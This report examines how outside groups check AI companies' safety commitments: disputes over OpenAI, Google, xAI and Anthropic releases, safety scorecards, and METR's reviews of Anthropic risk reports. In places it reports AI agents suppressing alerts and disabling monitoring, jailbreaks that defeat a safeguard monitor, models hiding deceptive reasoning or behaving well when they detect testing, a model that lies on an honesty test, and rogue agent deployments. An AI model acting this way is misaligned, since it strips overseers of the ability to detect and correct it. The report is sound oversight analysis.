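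The Associated Press also reported that Bonta cites OpenAI's discovery, disclosed in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The discovery closely resembles the danger described in the disputed table. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex ever did this, but it makes the missing safeguards look less like a technicality.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). For now, a repeat of the Codex dispute might not raise a legal question,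 because the disputed clause was about internal use and the document that OpenAI has used for SB 53 since May 2026 deals largely with external releases.

The same month, OpenAI said its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it had paused some internal work until stronger security was ready. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether pausing some work was enough depends on what work continued, and on whether OpenAI had by then specified the safeguards or revised the rule. An outsider would struggle to find out what work continued.

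### Google's late report and Deep Think

Google's cases are mainly about timing. In late March 2025 it gave the public an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which followed about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first version an experiment, not a full release. But people could already use the model, and a safety report is most useful before they start using it.

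The second case began on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

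A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along, and that users therefore had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

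That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the timing and the jump in the score. The higher score alone doesn't prove it, because a mode like Deep Think can improve its answers by using more computing power on each question. But the commitment doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is correct. It covers any material increase in performance, and it is hard to argue that more than doubling a score isn't one.

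Google's second reply matters more to whether it broke its commitment, because the passage Gallagher quotes promises evaluation, and Google says it did evaluate. If so, it may have kept the promise without giving the public a way to check. The two replies are also hard to reconcile, since a company that believes its old tests are sufficient has less reason to mention new ones. Mowshowitz did not discuss the commitment's wording, but found it unacceptable that Google had released the update without discussing safety at all.

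### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI gave the Midas Project its simplest case because it had committed itself to a number. Its first draft framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version came out that August, six months after the date xAI had set itself. Under this version, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it does not believe when someone gives it a reason to.

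A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answered that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do, than in one that only talks.

xAI's argument is not absurd. MASK puts a model in conversations that a coding tool will rarely meet, and a high score there need not mean that it lies about its code. But Gallagher describes a limit with no exception for coding models, and xAI offered its exception to explain a release that was otherwise over the limit. If it thought the test unsuitable for such models, it could have said so in the framework it had published a week before.

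xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she must mean dishonesty, because she places it just below the limit. On its face that release complied. It also shows how little a pass can mean, since a model that lies in 49% of such tests is hardly more trustworthy than one that lies in 51%. A result so close to the line naturally raises the question of whether xAI trained or tested the model with the limit in mind, but the number alone can't answer it.

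### Anthropic's changes to its own rules

Gallagher considered Anthropic's 2023 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the strongest commitment any frontier company had made. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to put matching safeguards in place or pause. The company later changed the policy in ways that left less for a watchdog to check.

An early example is the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic had promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released the model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After the article was published,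 Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching those capabilities, and these were missing.

Anthropic did not violate the policy in force at the time on this point, but it had dropped part of a promise it made publicly in 2023 before the promise came due. The main list of past policy versions on its website did not mention the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

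A bigger change followed when SB 53 made safety frameworks enforceable. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Calvin said it had no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and that Anthropic was the first company to create such a weaker alternative. OpenAI did something similar a few months later.

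In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy with version 3.0, which dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company publishes a report under the new version on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and keeps a "roadmap" of planned safety work. Large advances in capability need approval from senior figures, including the chief executive and the board. Anthropic also lists the rules it thinks the whole industry should follow, without clearly promising to follow them if others don't.

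| Document | Dates | What Anthropic must do about a dangerous model | Enforceable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, up to version 2.2 | September 2023 to February 2026 | Put the required safeguards in place or pause | No |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | From shortly before January 2026 | Assess it against tiers of risk, with no binding safeguards attached | Yes |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | From February 2026 | Report on the risk and explain its decision, with no promise to pause alone | No |

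Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and argued for the change, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model was dangerous could stop the business, so the people testing it had a reason not to reach that conclusion. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

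His point is serious and applies to every framework of this type. A rule that stops a company when a test comes out badly gives the company a reason to want a good result. Removing the rule relieves that pressure, but the test was important because a bad result would stop the company. Another solution would be to have someone outside the company run the test.

Anthropic also reviewed the policy and concluded that it had led the company to build better safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, which legislators in California and New York then built on. But it found that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had moved slowly. In his first article on version 3.0, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. He still thought the company had broken promises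 that people had relied on, and that companies and governments would now find it harder to trust such commitments.

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard policies like this one as soon as they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She is quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* as saying that the company's policies had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that existing chatbots do.

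### The MisAnthropic Statement and Amodei's reply

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" else (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

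Documents support the organisers' three charges to different degrees. They confirm that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They also largely support the charge that it warns about AI systems that improve themselves while presenting the same process to investors as a strength. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A company can sincerely believe that something is both dangerous and profitable, but Anthropic emphasised rather different things to investors and the public.

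The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York. Amodei had already said that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Comparing policies with releases can't settle this disagreement, because most lobbying happens in meetings and private drafts.

The long list of signatories adds authority to the statement but no evidence. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston also signed, which makes it harder for the Midas Project to present its checks of Anthropic as neutral, though anyone can still compare its findings with the documents.

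Amodei had answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. Calvin had listed nine things he thought were at odds with Anthropic's image. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the new scaling policy, the compliance framework, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back.

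In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He treated the computing deals and the research spending as ordinary business, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the scaling policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

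In most of the reply, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. It had built filters against biological weapons so strict that biologists joked about them and competitors used them as a selling point. It had refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. It also had its Mythos models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their defences against hackers. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

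If accurate, these accounts are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic's concern for safety is only branding, but not against the complaint about broken commitments. A company can make sacrifices in one area and withdraw a promise in another, and people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the promise have still lost something.

However, Watchtower's approach of comparing acts with promises catches broken promises but gives no credit for restraint that nobody had promised. In late November Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic says it slowed down alone, but nobody outside the company could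 have held it to that because Version 3.0 contained no promise to pause alone.

### Breaches, vague wording and danger

A clear mismatch between a policy and a release is good evidence that a company broke its commitment. The xAI case comes close to this, because xAI set a numerical limit and Grok Code Fast 1 scored above it. Even so, the mismatch does not show that the model was dangerous. xAI might have set the limit too low or chosen a test with little relevance to coding.

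A company can also follow its framework exactly and still release something harmful, especially if it wrote the framework to be easy to follow. Gallagher thinks Anthropic wrote its compliance framework this way, and therefore expects that an auditor would find the company had complied with it.

A watchdog can't use this method to identify a breach when the commitment is vague. OpenAI's framework says a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI hired testers to attack the monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat the safeguards across a range of requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its own testers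 had found were no reason to hold back the release, partly because it had other defences and could ban offenders. Mowshowitz thought the results showed that many more jailbreaks must exist. Either way, a watchdog can't call the release a breach, because OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means.

This gives companies an incentive to make fewer or vaguer commitments and to disclose less. Mowshowitz noted that SB 53 made it possible to hold OpenAI to its framework, but that the critics were also punishing it for making good commitments and admitting it had not met them. If OpenAI had left the misalignment clause out in 2025, or left the note out of the system card, critics would have had much less to find. xAI could avoid a repeat of its own case by replacing the 50% limit with a vague promise to take honesty seriously.

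People who have studied the problem disagree about how to fix it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who served in the Trump administration, has argued that SB 53 rightly doesn't prescribe what frameworks must contain, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't think the companies should either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board overseen by the SEC writes the standards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would choose the outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. A watchdog could then compare a release with rules that the company didn't write and couldn't change just before the release.

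## Scorecards that rate companies against fixed criteria

Several groups already score or grade AI companies against criteria that the companies did not write, so a reader can compare OpenAI with Google, or with a smaller developer such as Cohere. No law requires companies to meet these criteria, but a low grade can embarrass them. Scorers who mark down vague wording also give companies a reason to make their promises specific.

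### How scorers reach a number

Scorers break a concept too broad to measure directly, such as transparency, into questions specific enough to answer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) calls these questions indicators, and one of them is whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Scorers then add up the answers to form an index, much like the United Nations' Human Development Index for countries.

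Scorers must also decide what counts as evidence. Some accept only what a company itself has published, while others use press reports or questionnaires. Graders answer each question from that evidence, and weights determine how much each answer counts towards the total. Some scorers let companies respond. The Transparency Index team sent companies their first scores in 2023 to give them a chance to dispute them, and now asks companies to submit reports on their own practices (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

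Results depend heavily on the weights and on whether graders count documents or judge their quality. Suppose two companies are graded on the same three criteria, and Company A has published a thin document on each, while Company B has published careful documents on two and nothing on the third. Company A would score higher if graders counted documents, but Company B could score higher if they judged quality, depending on the weight of the third criterion.

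| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Published, quality 3 out of 10 | Published, quality 9 out of 10 |
| Protection against theft | Published, quality 4 out of 10 | Nothing published, 0 out of 10 |
| Channel for staff concerns | Published, quality 4 out of 10 | Published, quality 8 out of 10 |
| Share of criteria with a document | 100% | 67% |
| Average quality, equal weights | 37% | 57% |
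| Average quality, theft weighted at 60% | 38% | 34% |

Company A ranks above Company B if graders count documents, but below it if they judge quality. If the graders then give security against theft 60% of the weight, A ranks first again, although neither company has changed anything. B's score of zero for security is also ambiguous, because B may have excellent security that it keeps secret.

### Promises to the White House

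Wang, Huang and colleagues ran into all of these problems in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), which scored the seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023 and the nine that joined later. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

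Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls 76% substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, one indicator ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

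Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from the data analytics firm Palantir, which scores zero in the text but full marks in the table. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce images or audio, so most of these earned full marks without doing anything.

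The choice of weights also changed whether Google or Microsoft ranked higher. If every indicator counts equally, Google scores 77% and Microsoft 73%. If every commitment counts equally, Microsoft scores 74% and Google 72%. The commitment on rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two indicators and the one on public reporting has seven, so weighting commitments equally makes a point on the first worth three and a half times as much as a point on the second. Microsoft did better on rewarding outsiders, and Google did better on public reporting.

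A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score zero on a commitment it had kept. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might, for instance, have shared information about risks with the government in private. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information, because they had announced agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

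Other promises were too vague to score with confidence. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies' own claims also did little to clarify the scoring. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

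Wang and colleagues concluded that what companies had done to keep their promises remained "highly uncertain" more than two years after the first companies signed. The 53% average is therefore best read as a measure of what companies could show they had done. It isn't a reliable minimum for what they did, because it includes points for promises that didn't apply to them. The researchers recommended that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, for example after six months.

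### How firm the safety frameworks are

Safety frameworks are easier to score in one respect, because companies publish them and a grader can examine the whole document. METR had already compared which topics twelve of them cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, went further and scored how fully and firmly each one commits the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management.

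The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the decisions. A framework that doesn't mention a criterion scores 0% on it, one that partly addresses it scores 25%, and only an exemplary one scores 100%.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a standard that a young industry was unlikely to meet, so the low scores alone are not very informative. Their "peer ceiling" is more useful. It is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion, and it came to 54%, three times the median. For each of those best practices, at least one company already thought it could commit to it in writing.

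The gap was largest in governance, where the composite would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow governance practices from banks or airlines but mostly haven't. In risk analysis the composite would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for measuring some of these risks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

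Companies lost many points for the wording of their promises. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Some became looser over time. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version it promised only that it "may" give outside testers fuller copies of its publications. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the third compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no figure. When a company doesn't explain such a change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. The researchers credited Anthropic with explaining at length why it dropped its promise to pause.

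They also found few people or bodies with the independence to challenge a decision:

- Eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail.
- Seven scored zero for internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta.
- Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver described a strong risk committee on the board.
- G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews too, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.
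- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better suited to helping a company learn than to helping outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording is reasonable for learning, since much about AI risk is uncertain, but it leaves California little to enforce under SB 53.

### Grades from a panel of experts

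The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports, tests of the models and a survey sent to all nine companies, five of which answered.

A panel of seven then gave letter grades. It included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, president of the AI policy group Encode. The panellists graded only domains they knew well, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The staff averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged the domains, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's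 *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Main recommendations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Restore the promise to pause; use numerical risk thresholds; strengthen safeguards on military use |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Stop leaders overriding the internal Safety Advisory Group; assess risks before broad internal use |
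| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Make clear who can halt a release; accept an independent audit; restore pause commitments |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Protect whistleblowers better; arrange audits of its framework |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy; do more than follow Chinese regulation |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | Same as for Z.ai |
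| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | Build a substantial safety team; tie test results to release decisions |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | Same as for Z.ai |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Publish a safety framework; engage seriously with existential risk |

Seven of the eight companies graded both times scored lower in 2026, some only slightly. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points, enough to cross the boundary between the two grades at 2.3. The new edition still gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence.

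The larger changes are harder to interpret because the Index itself had changed. Two panellists had left, one had joined, and there were new indicators for serious incidents and military work, on which the reviewers were often critical. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* pointed out that the panel's concern about defence contracts is a judgement on company policy and does not show that a model is unsafe. Meta answered the survey this time and xAI did not, the reverse of December, which may help explain why Meta rose and xAI fell. But DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, fell further than xAI.

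All nine companies did poorly on existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing took place only after a period of broad internal use.

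Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though the company had just withdrawn its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel may have given more weight to the detail in Anthropic's policy, or the new mix of panellists may have been more generous. Readers cannot check either explanation because the individual grades are confidential.

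By recommending that Anthropic restore the promise, the panel also rejected the company's argument that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises. The panel thought that companies will all lower their standards if each makes its caution depend on its competitors, though both arguments could be right.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

The Transparency Index has a narrower scope than the others. It measures how much a company publishes on 100 topics, from training data and water use to whistleblower protection. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, but the two are not strictly comparable because the researchers had replaced many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024, for example, the developer AI21 Labs disclosed the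 computing power and energy used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises | Stelling and colleagues: frameworks | Future of Life Institute: summer 2026 | Wan and colleagues: transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80%, 2nd of 16 | 34%, 1st of 12 | C+, 1st of 9 | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 83%, 1st | 33%, 2nd | C, 2nd | Middle group |
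| Google | 77%, 3rd | 20%, 5th | C, 3rd | Middle group |
| Meta | 67%, joint 5th | 21%, 4th | D+, 4th | Middle group |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16%, joint 8th | F, 7th | 14 out of 100, joint last of 13 |
| IBM | 53%, 7th | Not scored | Not graded | 95 out of 100, 1st |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in three of the four columns, and xAI scores poorly in every column that includes it. The scorers borrow from one another, which makes this agreement less impressive. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, though its own panel gave the grades. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Transparency Index, and the two teams share members.

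The scorecards' results differ most clearly on transparency. Frontier Model Forum members ranked highest for keeping their commitments to the White House, but the five that Wan and colleagues scored for the Transparency Index all ranked in the middle. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, scored well above them. Many of the index's questions are about data, computing and who uses a model, which the White House commitments barely cover. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities and still refuse to reveal what it trained them on. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid ranking last but have little reason to aim for first.

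Scorers also disagree about how Google DeepMind and Meta compare. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by one percentage point, which is too small a gap to mean much when graders have to choose between scores such as 25% and 50%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The difference comes mainly from what each scorer counts. Meta makes firmer promises in its framework about studying threats and monitoring models after release, while the other two scorecards also cover safety research and reports on particular models. A regulator might care more about the promises, while someone deciding which company to work for might care more about the research.

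The scores also date from different times, so a reader who compares them may be comparing different policies as well as different methods. The scores for White House promises describe companies as they were at the end of 2024. The framework scores cover the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, while Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

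### Objections and the scorers' replies

Scoring undisclosed practices as failures can be unfair. A company that guards its models well but keeps its methods secret gets the same zero as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues replied that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish, and could usually say more without harming their security or business. They accepted that full openness about security could help thieves, but noted that at least one company had met each of the indicators on protecting weights. The Future of Life Institute was more cautious, acknowledging that its graders often couldn't distinguish a poor safety practice from a poorly disclosed one. The objection is strongest for commitments that never included a duty to publish, and weak for frameworks, which exist partly so that outsiders can read them.

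Scorecards can also reward companies for policies that are ineffective or ignored. Stelling and colleagues conceded that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high for any model to reach. It could also ignore its own framework. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, yet the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies behind the frontier may make bold promises more easily because they are less likely to have to keep them, which could partly explain why G42 came third. In the Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of the score reflects effort spent on the index itself.

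The AI Safety Index partly avoids this by including the models' safety test results and the record of harm. xAI failed that domain, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors. But the Institute warned that the tests miss many harms, including damage to users' mental health, and should be treated as a minimum.

Small panels are another weakness, because one harsh or generous grader can move an average. Seven people graded the AI Safety Index, and some domains had fewer graders. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the panellists' backgrounds shaped their judgements and that letting each expert decide what mattered made the grades less consistent, but it defended this freedom as a way to use their expertise. SaferAI relied on four researchers, two to give the first scores and two to review them. As a safeguard, it published the score, supporting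 quotation and reasoning for all 780 judgements, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

Critics could also object that the Institute campaigns on AI while grading the companies. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement is similar to the Institute's own 2023 call for a pause, and a company could reject it and still test its models carefully. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the Institute's survey. If graders gave every indicator in the domain equal weight, each of these two would make up only a sixtieth of the overall grade.

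The Institute responds that it leaves the grading to outside experts chosen for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. That description fits some panellists better than others. Revanur's organisation, Encode, lobbies on AI law, and its general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of weakening or breaking their safety commitments. Revanur may still have graded fairly, but outsiders cannot recalculate the results without her grades.

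Scorers who don't campaign can also have conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and later ranked it third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Both teams disclosed these ties. The Transparency Index team added that it had finalised its scores before Klyman left, and that a colleague had independently reviewed his work.

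## Investigations by outsiders given access to a company

Scorecards are based mostly on public documents, but an evaluator inside a company can ask to see its private records. In 2025 METR's staff reviewed an Anthropic document, and by October 2026 six of them had desks in the company's offices. OpenAI also let METR in after the Hugging Face break-in, but only for a few days.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

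In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the "sabotage risk" posed by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that this risk, which it defined as the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting its successors' training data, was very low. On 20 August it gave a small METR team the full text and the redacted version it planned to publish.

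According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing staff, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not penalised the model for writing down deceptive reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to hide its intentions, so people who read its reasoning would find nothing wrong.

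Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had apparently missed the mistake, and a reader of the public version could not have discovered it.

METR also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had cut technical details about how it filters data, trains its models and changes them from one generation to the next. METR thought the cuts were small, and reasonable because the details could have helped competitors. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about how much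 more capable Opus 4 could be than earlier models, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shown METR.

METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review had raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Two of the three significant issues concerned misbehaviour that tests might miss. A model might pursue a bad aim without writing about it, or it might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness). The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage. METR was not very worried about any of these, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that applies less to more capable models.

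For its review, METR interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers and could not verify the company's estimates of the computing power behind its models. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication but changed nothing. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the process.

In March 2026 METR published its review of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it had noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment tests had not caught, and it suspected there was more. METR also said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have such evidence when deciding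 whether to release a model.

METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low, and METR replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff also drew on an earlier review, for which they had read five passages missing from a public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, so they had much more evidence than a public critic would have had.

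METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR made its own assessment, whereas the reviews above all began with an argument that Anthropic had chosen to make. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said that none had editorial control. xAI, which does poorly on most scorecards, was not among the four.

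### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Frontier Risk Report also documented dozens of incidents in which agents clearly acted against their developers' intentions. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies keep a log of such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI soon gave METR a chance to try such an investigation.

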